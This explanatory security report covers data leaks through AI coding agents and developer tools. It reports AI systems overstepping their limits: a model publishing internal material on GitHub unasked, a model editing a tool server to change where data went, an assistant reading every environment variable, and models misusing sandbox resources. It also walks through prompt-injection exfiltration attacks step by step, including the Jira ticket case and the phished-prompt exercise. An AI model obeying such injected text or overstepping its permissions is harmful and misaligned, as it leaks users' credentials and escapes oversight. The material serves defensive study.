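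The agent only reads one file and writes another. The editor makes the network request, so requiring approval for the agent's network commands doesn't stop it. Asking the developer to review the change may not help either. Tom's Hardware's *Critical flaws found in AI development tools are dubbed an 'IDEsaster'* reports that the request still went out when the editor showed a preview of the edit.

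A web address can carry much more data than a domain name lookup. Web servers generally accept addresses of 2,000 characters, and a simple encoding that uses 64 characters carries log₂ 64 = 6 bits in each. If the secret takes up nearly the whole address, one request can carry almost 2,000 × 6 = 12,000 bits, or 1,500 bytes. That is about 12 times the 125 bytes in a lookup, and enough for most keys and passwords.

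NVD's *CVE-2025-49150 Detail* (2025) attributes the flaw in Cursor, one of the affected editors, to a setting that allowed schema downloads by default, and lists it as fixed in version 0.51.0. The Hacker News also names Roo Code, JetBrains Junie, GitHub Copilot, Kiro.dev and Claude Code as vulnerable to the schema attack. Anthropic addressed it in Claude Code with a security warning.

Cursor's fix turned off the downloads. In *Lack of JSON support due to CVE-2025-49150*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a developer complains that this removed suggestions even for the most common settings files. Visual Studio Code has since added a list of trusted domains for schemas, but Cursor had not adopted it when a member of its team replied. The team member suggested turning downloads on only in trusted projects, but agreed that this doesn't limit which files an agent can read. An agent working in a trusted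 project could still send a secret from elsewhere on the machine.

Keeping schemas on the developer's machine would avoid this trade-off. Visual Studio Code can already read a schema from the project folder or an installed extension without sending a request to an address in the JSON file. However, somebody has to update the local copies.

Marzouk told The Hacker News that makers of AI editors "treat their features as inherently safe because they've been there for years". Schema downloads were less risky when the developer wrote the project's settings files. As with Hardy's compiler, they became dangerous when the program around them gained new authority.

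### Ordinary system tools that can upload

An attacker who has broken into a computer can often send files out using programs already on it. Security researchers call this use of existing programs living off the land. Barr-Smith, Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues, in *Survivalism* (2021), found that on average 9.41% of Windows malware samples used recognised legitimate programs for harmful ends. The share was 26.26% among samples from the most advanced groups, many of them state-sponsored.

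Two public catalogues list such programs. LOLBAS covers Windows, and GTFOBins covers Linux and similar systems. Both classify a program by what an attacker can make it do. The functions in LOLBAS include running code, copying, downloading and uploading. GTFOBins includes opening a command prompt and reading, writing, uploading or downloading a file. A program can appear under several functions.

GTFOBins, for example, lists whois under uploads, although people normally use whois to find out who registered a domain name. The program sends the caller's query to a server as plain text and prints the answer. The caller can choose the server and put anything in the query, including the contents of a file. Nobody has fixed this, because a lookup tool has to send the caller's text to a server.

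A reviewer can use the catalogues to check which programs on a machine have a known upload function. They are less useful as a list of programs to remove. Barr-Smith and colleagues found that administrators use many of the commands in LOLBAS every day. A program that isn't in a catalogue may still be able to send data.

### What monitoring can still use

An organisation that has to keep these tools can try to detect their misuse. The Exfiltration Framework from Talos, the security research group of the network company Cisco, examines how to do this. It groups 16 legitimate tools into three categories and describes how they start, how they communicate and what traces they leave when attackers use them to steal data.

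| Category | Tools covered | Most useful signals, according to Cisco Talos |
|---|---|---|
| Built into the operating system | PowerShell, robocopy, xcopy, bitsadmin, curl, wget | Which program started the tool, encoded parameters, timing |
| Installed on users' machines or servers | rclone, Syncthing, restic, GoodSync, MOVEit, PSCP | Renamed programs, configuration files left behind |
| Made for cloud services | AWS CLI, AzCopy, Google Cloud CLI, S3 Browser | Unusual destinations, which account is involved |

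Cisco Talos found that network traffic from data theft usually looks like normal business traffic. Most of the tools used for theft send encrypted data over HTTPS, the protocol secure websites use, often to a well-known cloud company. The long connections and steady flow of data also resemble a backup. Many monitoring systems skip traffic to large cloud companies to avoid constant alarms, so they may not examine these transfers.

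An unusual destination can still reveal a theft if defenders know where that tool and machine normally send data. If a payroll server has sent backups to one storage service for a year, a transfer to a second service deserves attention. If the usual and new destinations are with the same cloud company, the defender has to check which account owns the storage. Cisco Talos recommends cloud security products that can identify which accounts and storage areas belong to the organisation. These products can also check whether the user who started the transfer normally uses that storage.

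Transfer volume is more informative when the monitor adds it up over time, because attackers often split data into small pieces. Suppose an alarm goes off for any single transfer above 100 MB. A thief who sends 10 MB an hour never triggers it, but has moved a 1 GB archive after 100 hours, or just over four days. A weekly total would show the extra gigabyte if the machine normally sends much less, but no total would reveal the theft of a 40-byte key.

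Evidence on the machine can help defenders interpret the traffic. Attackers have repeatedly renamed rclone, a program that copies files to cloud storage, to make it look harmless. The renamed copy still takes rclone's distinctive parameters and may leave the same configuration files. Other tools leave almost nothing on disk, so defenders need a record of the commands made as they ran.

The framework is based on the tools' behaviour and on reports of past thefts. Cisco Talos did not measure how many thefts its signals would catch or how many false alarms they would cause. Barr-Smith and colleagues did measure detection, but of malicious code run through system tools, not uploads. They tested ten antivirus products against six Windows tools, and nine months after the first test the products caught 25 of the 60 attempts. When the researchers changed the malicious code but kept the same commands,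 they evaded detection in 19 of those 25 cases.

The missing false-alarm rate matters because thefts are rare. Suppose an organisation makes 10,000 legitimate transfers in a day and suffers one theft. A signal that catches every theft but also flags 1% of legitimate transfers would produce 100 false alarms, so an analyst would have to find the theft among 101 alerts.

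## How can telemetry and log uploads be redirected?

An uploader is the part of a program that sends telemetry, logs or crash reports to a server. Developers usually make the server's address a setting that can be changed, rather than building it into the code. Some organisations run their own server because they don't want outsiders to hold their records. Others need their data to stay in one region, so monitoring services offer regional addresses. SigNoz, for example, puts the customer's region in the host name. Developers also need to send test data to their own machine to keep it separate from real records.

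Whoever can change the address decides who receives the data, so the risk depends on where the uploader looks for it.

| Where the address is set | Who can normally change it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The program's developers | Build time |
| Configuration file in a protected system folder | An administrator | Deploy time |
| Environment variable | The user, or any program that starts the uploader | Run time, when the program starts |
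| File in a project folder | Anyone who can contribute to the project or publish one | Run time, when the user opens the folder |

A program inherits its environment variables from whatever started it, so a startup script can change the upload address without editing the uploader's own files. A configuration file in a project folder is more exposed because developers routinely download projects written by strangers, who can set the address in that file without access to the developer's machine.

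Many programs read several of these places and have a rule for which one takes precedence. Setting the destination in a protected system file doesn't prevent redirection if a project file can override it.

### Claude Code and the project's settings file

Claude Code reads some of its settings from a file inside the project, so that a team can share them. Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026), of the security company Check Point, found in *Caught in the Hook* that this file could set environment variables, including ANTHROPIC_BASE_URL, which holds the address where Claude Code sends its requests to Anthropic's models.

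The researchers pointed this address at a recording program on their own machine, to watch the traffic. Several requests left while Claude Code was still asking whether they trusted the folder, and every request carried their full API key. An attacker could use this flaw, CVE-2026-21852, as follows:

1. The attacker puts a settings file containing the address of their own server in a repository. The repository can be new, or the attacker can add the file to an existing project along with some useful code.
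2. A developer downloads the repository and starts Claude Code in its folder.
3. Claude Code reads the file and adopts the address.
4. Claude Code sends its opening requests to the attacker's server, with the developer's API key in a header.
5. The developer reads the question about trust. Answering "no" doesn't help, because the attacker already has the key.

Encryption doesn't prevent this, because an encrypted connection proves that the server owns the name in the address, and the attacker owns that name. The attack also doesn't need prompt injection, since the program sends the key before any model replies.

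The opening requests also included file names and recent commit messages (developers' notes on their changes), but the key was more useful to a thief, who could use it to run up charges on the owner's account and reach files that colleagues had stored in the same workspace, a storage area shared by several keys. The service blocked downloads of files that users had uploaded, but Donenfeld and Vanunu got around this by having Claude copy a file. The service treated the copy as its own output and allowed them to download it.

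Check Point reported the flaw on 28 October 2025, and Anthropic fixed it on 28 December. NVD's *CVE-2026-21852 Detail* lists all versions before 2.0.65 as affected. Users with automatic updates received the fix. MITRE's *CVE-2026-21852* listed no known exploitation as of 21 January 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed the flaw.

Since the fix, Claude Code sends no requests until the user agrees to trust the folder. This stops the attack described above, but the main protection is now the user's decision, which later changes to the files can make outdated. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, once a user trusts a folder in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI or Google's Gemini CLI, that trust also covers every later change to its files. A developer may trust a harmless project and download a hostile settings file months later.

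Trusting a project can let it run code as well as control an upload address. Datadog Security Labs found in 2026 that a trusted repository could run its own code in Codex and Claude Code before the user typed a prompt. Code running with the user's permissions can send data anywhere the network allows, so fixing the upload address doesn't stop it from leaking data.

CVE-2026-21852 affected Claude Code's main connection to its service, not its telemetry. A telemetry address set in the same way raises the same problem, because an uploader also sends data automatically and often attaches a key for the monitoring service. The victim may be even less likely to notice, because redirected logs don't interrupt the developer's work, while redirected model requests stop the assistant from working unless the attacker forwards them.

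### OpenTelemetry's address settings

OpenTelemetry is an open-source standard for producing and sending telemetry, including metrics, logs and traces (records of the steps a program takes to handle a request). Its specification requires every exporter, its term for an uploader, to have a configurable address, and defines environment variables for setting it. By default, the exporter sends data to a program on the same machine, so nothing leaves the machine unless that program forwards it.

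One variable sets a general address for all telemetry, but metrics, logs and traces each have their own variable that overrides it. An administrator who sets only the general address may not realize that a user can still send the logs to another server.

Other variables set the headers sent with each upload, which can determine which account receives the data. SigNoz, for example, identifies the customer by an access key in a header. Someone who replaces that key with their own can receive the data without changing the host name. Attackers have used accounts at ordinary analytics services to collect stolen data.

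Claude Code can export telemetry through OpenTelemetry. By default, the export omits prompt text and the contents of files that its tools read, but other settings include them, up to 60 KB per item. Anthropic's *Changelog* for April 2026 lists a new debugging option that exports the full text of requests to the model and its replies, which can include any file the agent has read. An attacker who could set these options and the export address could therefore have prompts and file contents sent to their own server.

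According to Anthropic, Claude Code now ignores OpenTelemetry's exporter variables in a project's settings files, so a repository can't use them to turn telemetry on, choose where it goes or add content to it. Developers can still set the variables for themselves, and administrators can set them for everyone. A project can still turn some telemetry off, which might help an attacker avoid notice, unless a higher-priority setting prevents it.

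*Claude Code v2.1.250 to v2.1.251 Key Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) lists an August 2026 fix by Anthropic for project settings that could turn on detailed tracing or the logging of full requests. The same release began to require approval when a project sets certain extra headers on model requests, including headers that affect credentials, routing or the customer's organisation. As with telemetry, a header can change who receives or pays for a request even if the address stays the same.

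A setup guide from Fiddler, a monitoring company, still lists the project's settings file as one place to put the telemetry address and access key. Current versions of Claude Code ignore both values in that file, but anyone who can read the repository can read a key stored there.

Google's *Trusted Folders* describes a broader rule in Gemini CLI, which ignores a project's entire settings file and any environment variable files when the folder is untrusted. This also blocks dangerous settings that nobody has thought of yet, but only until the user trusts the folder. Claude Code's telemetry rule still applies after that, but it covers only certain variables. A program could use both rules.

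Administrators also need to stop users from redirecting an organisation's telemetry, by accident or on purpose. In Claude Code, they can set the general address for telemetry in managed settings, which users can't override. Before version 2.1.217, a user could set a separate address for logs that overrode the general one. Claude Code now removes any such address when it starts. Until version 2.1.251, a separate address for detailed tracing could override the general address in the same way.

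An access key needs the same protection as the address. If an administrator supplies the key and a user supplies the address, the program sends the organisation's key to a server the user chose. Claude Code therefore removes the user's telemetry addresses whenever managed settings contain a key.

Anthropic describes a similar problem with plugin marketplaces, the catalogues Claude Code installs extensions from. Before version 2.1.228, Claude Code merged entries with the same name from different settings files, so it could combine a key from one file with an address from another. It now takes the whole entry from one file. Other programs can also accept an address and its key only from the same place.

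Environment variables can redirect requests on servers too. Some organisations send their developers' requests through a gateway, a server that passes them on to a cloud company's copy of the model. Anthropic's *Changelog* for November 2026 records that its gateway now ignores base-address variables in its environment when it contacts Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's service. A variable left over from another program can therefore no longer redirect the requests, and an operator who wants a different address has to enter it in the gateway's own settings for that service.

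### Log4Shell

In the cases above, an attacker has to change a setting, but with Log4Shell (CVE-2021-44228), an attacker only had to get a program to log some text. This flaw in Log4j, a Java logging library that the Apache Software Foundation maintains, became public in December 2021 and received the maximum severity score of 10.

Log4j replaces placeholders called lookups with values, such as the version of Java in use. This is convenient when an administrator writes the placeholder in the logging configuration. However, Log4j also replaced placeholders in log messages, which often contain text from strangers. For instance, a web server may log whatever a visitor types into a search box.

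One type of lookup used JNDI, a Java feature that fetches objects by name, including from directory servers elsewhere on the network. An attacker could type a placeholder containing the address of their own server into the search box. When the program logged the search, Log4j contacted that server, which could reply with the location of code that vulnerable programs then loaded and ran.

The attacker could also steal data without running any code. Log4j allowed one placeholder inside another and filled in the inner one first, so the address could include the value of an environment variable, such as a password. The attacker could then read that value from the incoming request. Even if a firewall blocked the request, the name lookup before it could still leak the value. The leak also worked on newer versions of Java, which by default didn't load code in this way.

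Log4j still sent the log to its usual place, but it also opened a connection to a destination named in the text it was logging. A reviewer who checked only the configured log address would have found nothing wrong.

Apache's first fix, version 2.15.0, turned off lookups in messages by default. It also restricted JNDI lookups so that by default a directory lookup could contact only the machine it ran on, but both measures left gaps.

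Text from strangers could still trigger a lookup. Some applications attach extra values, such as the user's login name, to each log entry, and some logging configurations still replaced placeholders in those values. The restriction on addresses should then have blocked the connection, but the code that checked the address and the code that made the connection could interpret an unusual address differently. Researchers found addresses that passed the check as local but led to another machine.

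Apache first rated the remaining flaw, CVE-2021-45046, at 3.7 out of 10 because it believed an attacker could only make a program stop responding. It raised the score to 9.0 after researchers showed that attackers could still steal data and, on some systems, run code from a remote server.

Version 2.16.0 followed within days, removing message lookups completely and disabling JNDI unless an administrator turned it on. This was a stronger repair because it no longer depended on recognising every dangerous address. By default, Log4j could not turn logged text into a JNDI connection, however the attacker wrote it. Administrators could still use other lookups in their configuration. Removing unneeded features is a useful design rule for other tools too.

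Later that month, version 2.17.1 fixed a flaw that let someone who could edit the logging configuration run code by naming a JNDI data source in it. That attack required far more access than Log4Shell, since a website visitor can't normally edit the server's configuration. Programs that still use Log4j 2 should run version 2.17.1 or later, or the equivalent fix for older versions of Java.

### Support files and crash reports

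The contents of an upload may still be dangerous even if nobody can redirect it. Anthropic says its managed telemetry settings change "where telemetry is delivered, not what Claude Code collects". The same applies to support bundles, the collections of logs, settings and other diagnostic files that customers send to a vendor when something goes wrong.

A 2023 breach at Okta, which runs login systems for other companies, shows how diagnostic files can expose accounts. To investigate a fault, Okta's support staff may ask a customer for a HAR file, a recording of the traffic between a browser and a website. The recording can include session tokens, which a website gives the browser after the user logs in. The browser sends the token with each later request so that the user doesn't have to log in again. Anyone who copies a valid token may be able to use the account without a password or a second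 login step.

Okta's investigation found that an intruder had access to its support system from 28 September to 17 October 2023 and opened files belonging to 134 customers. The intruder used tokens from some of these files to take over sessions at five of the customers. The intruder got in with the password of a service account, an account meant for a program. An employee had saved that password in a personal Google account on a work laptop.

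BeyondTrust, a security company and one of the five customers, reported that an attacker used a token from its file within 30 minutes of the upload. BeyondTrust had sent the file to the right host and account, at Okta's request. Of the three conditions for a leak, one was met from the start because the file contained secrets, and another was met when the intruder's access let an unauthorized person see them.

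Okta needed the recording to find the fault, but rarely needed a working token. The safest time to remove the token is before the upload, because half an hour leaves the vendor little time to clean the file. Okta advised customers to do this, and Cloudflare, another of the five, published a tool for it. Since version 130, released in 2024, Chrome has left cookies and login headers out of exported recordings by default. These measures can miss a token that appears in a web address or in the text of a page. Logging out before sending the file adds some protection if the website then cancels the token.

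A stolen secret can still be used after the file is deleted. In November 2023 an intruder entered some of Cloudflare's internal systems using an access token and three service account credentials taken in the Okta breach. Cloudflare had replaced many other credentials but had missed these four.

Crash reports are harder to clean because they may contain a copy of whatever was in memory when the program failed. A Chinese hacking group may have obtained a key for forging logins to Microsoft customers' email from a crash report. Microsoft said in September 2023 that a report from 2021 had probably included the key by mistake, and that staff had moved the report from an isolated network to a less protected one for debugging. In March 2024 it added that it had not found a crash report containing the key, so this explanation remains unproven.

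Developers can reduce the risk by sending only a list of the functions that were running when the program failed, without their data. This is often enough to locate the fault. When the fault depends on the data, the program can keep the full report on the machine where it failed. Anthropic made a similar choice in November 2026 for its self-hosted runner, which runs Claude Code sessions on an organisation's own machines. The runner no longer uploads a debug log at the end of each session, and by default the log of a failed session stays on the machine. Anyone who needs it elsewhere has to copy it themselves, and can remove secrets first.

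## What changes when an AI agent chooses the parameters?

A bandwidth tester that accepts any host can send data to the wrong one whether a person or an AI agent enters the name, but far more people can influence the name an agent enters. An attacker can mislead an agent just by putting text where the agent will read it, such as a web page, a support ticket or a comment in source code, while misleading a human operator requires contacting that person and sounding convincing.

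That text may also have to be convincing. OpenAI finds that the most effective prompt injections increasingly resemble social engineering, the deception that fraudsters use on people. Outside researchers reported one example in 2025, an email about a company reorganisation that asked the reader's AI assistant to submit an employee's name and address to a supposed compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. Filters that scan incoming text usually miss messages like this, because recognising one is about as hard as recognising a lie.

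OpenAI compares an AI agent with a customer service worker who can grant refunds. Some customers will lie to get a refund, so the employer's payment system limits refunds whatever the worker believes. OpenAI recommends giving the agent the same controls a person would have in that job. For a tool that sends data, a destination the caller can't change serves the same purpose as the refund limit.

An agent, however, is harder to supervise than a worker. It can read a file, encode it and send it in several pieces while answering a single question, before the user has seen anything. An employer can train and discipline a worker, who will usually remember a warning, but an agent often starts a new session with no memory of the last one, so a correction may have no lasting effect. Records are also less useful, because a successful injection is logged only as a successful, authorised request, according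 to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026).

### From a support email to a tool parameter

The software developer Simon Willison, in *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes a test by the security company Zenity Labs in which a stranger's text ended up in a tool's parameters. The target was the code editor Cursor, connected to Jira, a program for tracking software tasks. Many companies automatically turn emails to their support desk into Jira tickets. The attack has five steps:

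1. The attacker emails the support desk, as any customer may, and includes disguised instructions.
2. The support software copies the email into a Jira ticket, as the company configured it to do.
3. A developer asks Cursor's agent to look at the ticket. The agent reads it with access the developer has granted.
4. The agent searches the project for a login token that matches the description in the ticket. The developer has allowed it to read the project.
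5. The agent adds the token to a web address named in the ticket and opens that address. The attacker's server records the token.

No person or program exceeds its permissions. The attacker chooses the source, the payload and the destination, and the developer only triggers the process.

In the last step, the stranger's text becomes a parameter. The model writes the tool call from everything in its context, including the developer's request and the ticket, and the software around the model runs the call. The tool receives a web address with no record of where each part came from, so it can't check whether the developer or a stranger chose the address.

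The ticket gave the token a harmless nickname, because models often refuse to steal keys, and included an instruction for the agent to leave the technical details out of its summary. The agent complied at least some of the time. Cursor replied that this was a known issue and advised users to connect only to trusted content. Willison considers that difficult because attackers have many ways to get text into a model's input.

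MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, lists a technique called *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* (AML.T0086). An attacker encodes sensitive information in a tool's input parameters and has the tool send it to a place the attacker controls, such as an inbox, document or server, as part of a seemingly legitimate action. The tool may be malicious, or it may be a legitimate one that the attacker invokes through prompt injection. A malicious tool can also change the inputs and destination of a legitimate tool that the victim is using normally.

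The definition covers tools "capable of performing write operations", and a reviewer who takes that literally will miss some leaks. The lookups that leaked keys from Claude Code wrote nothing, and neither did the web search tool in Notion, a program for shared documents. That tool accepted web addresses as well as search terms. Willison reports that a researcher used hidden text in a PDF to make Notion's agent put a client list into an address and "search" for it. As a short-term fix, Willison suggested that Notion stop the tool from accepting addresses.

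### Three conditions for an attack

Willison argues that an agent is vulnerable to this kind of theft when it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. These closely match the general conditions for a leak, except that the attacker influences the parameters through untrusted content instead of setting them directly.

An agent often gets the three abilities from different tools, but one tool can provide them all. Researchers at General Analysis showed this with a tool that connects agents to Supabase, a database service. In their scenario, a developer asks the agent to list recent support tickets. One ticket contains instructions to read a private table of access tokens and add its contents to the same ticket as a new message. The customer who opened the ticket can then read the tokens. No data goes to an unfamiliar server, so a network monitor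 would not detect the leak. Supabase's documentation recommends a read-only mode, which prevents the agent from writing the tokens to the ticket.

Removing any of the three conditions prevents the attack, and Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. He doesn't accept a model that merely resists most injections, because "99% is a failing grade" in security. Attackers can try again, and if each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

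### Leaks through web page previews

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent leaks data when a program automatically previews a web page. Many assistants fetch the title, description and text of any page the user mentions and add them to the model's context. The user may never see the description, which is normally meant for search engines and link previews.

Researchers at eBay built an assistant in Python around qwen2.5:7b, a small language model that ran on their own machine. In every run, they put a secret in the model's context and asked it to summarise a page. An instruction in the page's title, description, body or link text told the agent to send the secret to a collection server, either whole or in four pieces. They served the page either directly or through redirects, and ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

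The agent contacted the collection server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of the successful attacks, the answer on the user's screen showed no sign of the attack. In 120 other runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted the server, so the injected instructions were the cause.

The 88% counts any request to the attacker's server, including requests that didn't contain the secret. The first request contained sensitive data in about 97% of runs when the instruction was to send the secret whole, but in only 26% when the instruction was to split it. Splitting the secret makes each request look more innocent, but the small model often got the steps wrong. Across all 480 runs, the first request leaked sensitive data in about 295, or 61%. For split secrets, Lan and colleagues also report that sensitive data appeared within the first three requests less often than in the first request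 alone, which is impossible under their own definition.

They then tested defences, again with 30 runs each, using only instructions in the page's body that asked for the whole secret.

| Defence | Agent tried to send | Request got through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to ignore commands in web content | 67% | 67% |
| Tags marking web content as untrusted | 100% | 100% |
| Both of the above | 57% | 57% |
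| List of allowed domains | 100% | 0% |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83% | 0% |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23% | 0% |
| Filter for random-looking text | 0% | 0% |

The list of allowed domains gives the clearest result. The agent tried to send the secret every time, and the list blocked every attempt because the check didn't depend on the model. The test was easy, though, because the researchers chose an attacker's domain that was obviously not on the list. They warn that a real attacker could go through a legitimate site.

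The results for the two content filters are harder to interpret. A filter that inspects a request after the model has written it shouldn't change the attempt rate, yet the rate fell to 23% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoids random-looking values while such a filter is active, but a model isn't normally told whether one is.

Lan and colleagues deliberately favoured the attacker in other ways too, by placing a secret in the context and giving the model almost no safety instructions. They tested only one small model and did not test leaks through name lookups. They suspect that larger models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably and use tools better. In most results, however, the strongest commercial models are less vulnerable, probably because their developers train them to resist injections.

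### The phished prompt

In February 2026, during an authorised security exercise, a researcher at Anthropic tricked a colleague into pasting a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt came in an email that looked like an ordinary request for help. It mixed routine setup steps with instructions to read a file of cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude carried out those instructions in 24 of 25 runs.

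Anthropic reports results for Claude Opus 4.7 on a prompt injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when they made 100 attempts and adapted them as they went.

These figures are compatible because the attacker's text reached the model by different routes. In an injection test, a document or tool result contains instructions that differ from the user's request, so the model can detect the conflict. In the exercise, the user pasted in the attacker's instructions as the request. Anthropic's defences in the model rely on the user's intent, and here they had nothing unusual to detect. Developers sometimes ask an agent to read a settings file and upload something, so a model that refused all such requests would be much less useful.

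Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide to a more recent model, warns developers that the model may follow instructions inside pasted text, and advises them to mark such text. Marking it could help when a user pastes in an email to summarise, but wouldn't have helped in the exercise, because the employee wanted Claude to carry out the pasted instructions.

All 25 runs used the same prompt, so 96% isn't an estimate for phished prompts in general. But they show that a model can resist almost every injection in a benchmark and still send credentials to a stranger. Anthropic concludes that only the agent's environment could have stopped this leak, by blocking the outgoing request and keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

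Requiring a person to approve each action may not be a reliable safeguard. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approved about 93% of permission requests and paid less attention to each one as the number grew. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests are presumably harmless. But in the phishing exercise, the person who would have had to object had pasted in the prompt.

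Anthropic reduced requests for user approval by 84% by running commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment with no network access by default. It also built an automatic approval mode, which catches about 83% of actions that go beyond what the user asked for but lets the rest through.

### Leaks without an attacker

An agent can also leak data without being attacked, because sending the data seems to be a way to finish the task. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (April 2026) describes an employee at the company asking an early version of the model to prepare some code-related material. The model posted it as a public page on GitHub, a code-sharing website, which the employee hadn't wanted.

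Willison's conditions don't cover this case, because the agent didn't need untrusted content to leak the data. It had private data, a way to send it outside the company, and a mistaken idea of how to deliver the result. Keeping untrusted content away from an agent therefore doesn't prevent this kind of accident. A tool that could publish only to the company's own site would have kept the material inside the company.

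The same document describes a case in which the model edited the running process of a tool server, a program that supplies an agent with tools, to try to change the outside address to which the server sent data. A fixed destination protects data only if the agent can't alter the program that contains it. A tool should therefore run under an account the agent can't control, or on another machine.

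*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports a case from a company's routine code review. A coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file, so it read all the environment variables on the computer, including working passwords. It had also repeatedly read whole configuration files over ten sessions. The account comes from the security vendor NordLayer and relies partly on the agent's own description of its actions, so it is weaker evidence than an investigation of the network traffic would be. The mechanism is plausible, however, because whatever an agent reads normally goes to the model's provider in the next request, unless the model runs locally. If the organisation has not approved the provider to hold its passwords, sending them in that request is already a leak, even if the agent never calls a tool that sends data.

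In a much larger case, an approval feature in Claude Code exposed the secrets. When Claude Code prompts for approval to run a command, the user can choose "Yes, and don't ask again". Claude Code then saves a rule in a settings file in the project's folder, and if the rule records the exact command, it also records any password in that command. In November 2026 the security company Apiiro found 104,185 copies of this file on GitHub, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. About 1% of them, 1,122 files, held at least one real secret. Including older versions and related files, the total was 2,539 secrets.

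Claude Code sets the developer's version control software to ignore the file, but that setting stays on the developer's machine, so it doesn't protect copies of the project elsewhere. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners’ secrets on GitHub* adds that Claude had co-authored the change to the file in 539 of 1,105 affected repositories, so the agent probably helped to publish the secret in about half of them. Two common scanners for leaked secrets each flagged little more than half of the 1,122 files, and both missed 215.

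Apiiro reproduced the behaviour with the recent models Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, and attributed it to Claude Code rather than to the models. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the team was looking into ways to prevent it but that its first ideas might not fully work. Anthropic had not announced a fix when iTnews reported the story.

### Will better models solve the problem?

Models have become much better at resisting prompt injections. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a single strong attack on a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, and allowing 100 attempts raised the success rate to 63%. Anthropic gives figures of about 0.1% and 5–6% for Opus 4.7, a later model.

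TechFeed reports that Gray Swan and its partners then introduced a new test because Claude models had nearly reached the top score on the old one. The new test covers 28 scenarios in coding, using tools and operating graphical programs. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for several models. The newest figures come from a public tracker that Gray Swan launched in December 2026, which UA.News describes in *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*.

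| Model | Source of figures | One attempt | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Schneier on Security | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Schneier on Security | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Schneier on Security | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Schneier on Security | – | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | UA.News | – | 2.3% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | UA.News | – | 94.3% |

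Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matches or beats Opus 5 on every injection test in the card. In one test of browser agents, no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in any of 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

Newer models also overstep their limits less often when no attacker is involved. Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in deliberately weakened sandboxes. Claude Mythos 5 misused resources outside the sandbox in 25.8% of scenarios, compared with 0.6% to 1.6% for Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to eventually resist social engineering better than a person, although such a model may be too expensive for some uses.

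A low rate on one test can still be misleading. On the new Gray Swan test, 0.5% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded. VentureBeat reports that an attacking program that adapted to the model's responses succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, 14 times as often. Extra safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, describes a competition in which 464 people tried to take over AI agents without the user noticing. They made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models and succeeded against every model.

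Attackers can also spread their attempts over many victims. If one injected email reaches 1,000 agents and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect two successes without targeting any agent twice.

Better resistance to injections also doesn't stop leaks from a phished prompt, or from a settings file that saves passwords whichever model is running. According to Exame, Anthropic warns in its documentation for managed agents that a model's behaviour is not a security control, and advises customers to limit network access to the destinations they need.

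The strongest reason for designers to limit a tool is that they rarely choose which model will call it. A company may connect the tool to Gemini 4 Argon today and to a cheaper model next year. In Gray Swan's figures, attacks succeeded about 40 times as often against the most vulnerable model as against the most resistant one. If a tool's safety depends on the model, the tool is only as safe as the weakest model anyone connects to it. A destination fixed outside the agent's control stays the same whichever model calls the tool.

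Limits on the tool are not always enough, however. An email tool has to accept new recipients, and a research agent has to open pages that nobody listed in advance. Rules about which addresses an agent may open can reduce the risk, but the model still makes some of the choices. For such tools, the difference between a 2% and a 20% chance of a successful attack is a good reason to choose the more resistant model.

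## Why is a list of approved domains not enough?

The list of allowed domains worked in the eBay researchers' test because the attacker's server wasn't on it. But an attacker can often get past such a list by opening an account with a company whose domain is on the list. Storage services, code-hosting sites and AI companies accept data from anyone who signs up, often at a host name that customers share.

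### What the list can check

Programs encrypt most of their web traffic, so a firewall that limits outbound connections to approved domains can read very little of it. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes the firewall in Vercel Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code. When a program opens an encrypted connection, it first sends the host's name unencrypted. The firewall checks this name against the list of domains, and the numerical address against lists of allowed and blocked address ranges. If both pass, it normally lets the connection through without decrypting it.

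The path, the account and the request method are usually encrypted, so this check can't read them. Without the method, it can't distinguish fetching a file from sending one. An administrator who approves a site so that developers can download software from it therefore approves uploads to it too.

A firewall can check these details if it decrypts the request. It poses as the site, using a certificate that the sandbox trusts, reads the request and opens its own encrypted connection to the real site. Vercel does this only for domains whose rules require it. Decrypting everything would break programs that accept only the site's own certificate, and the firewall would have to handle passwords and private files in readable form.

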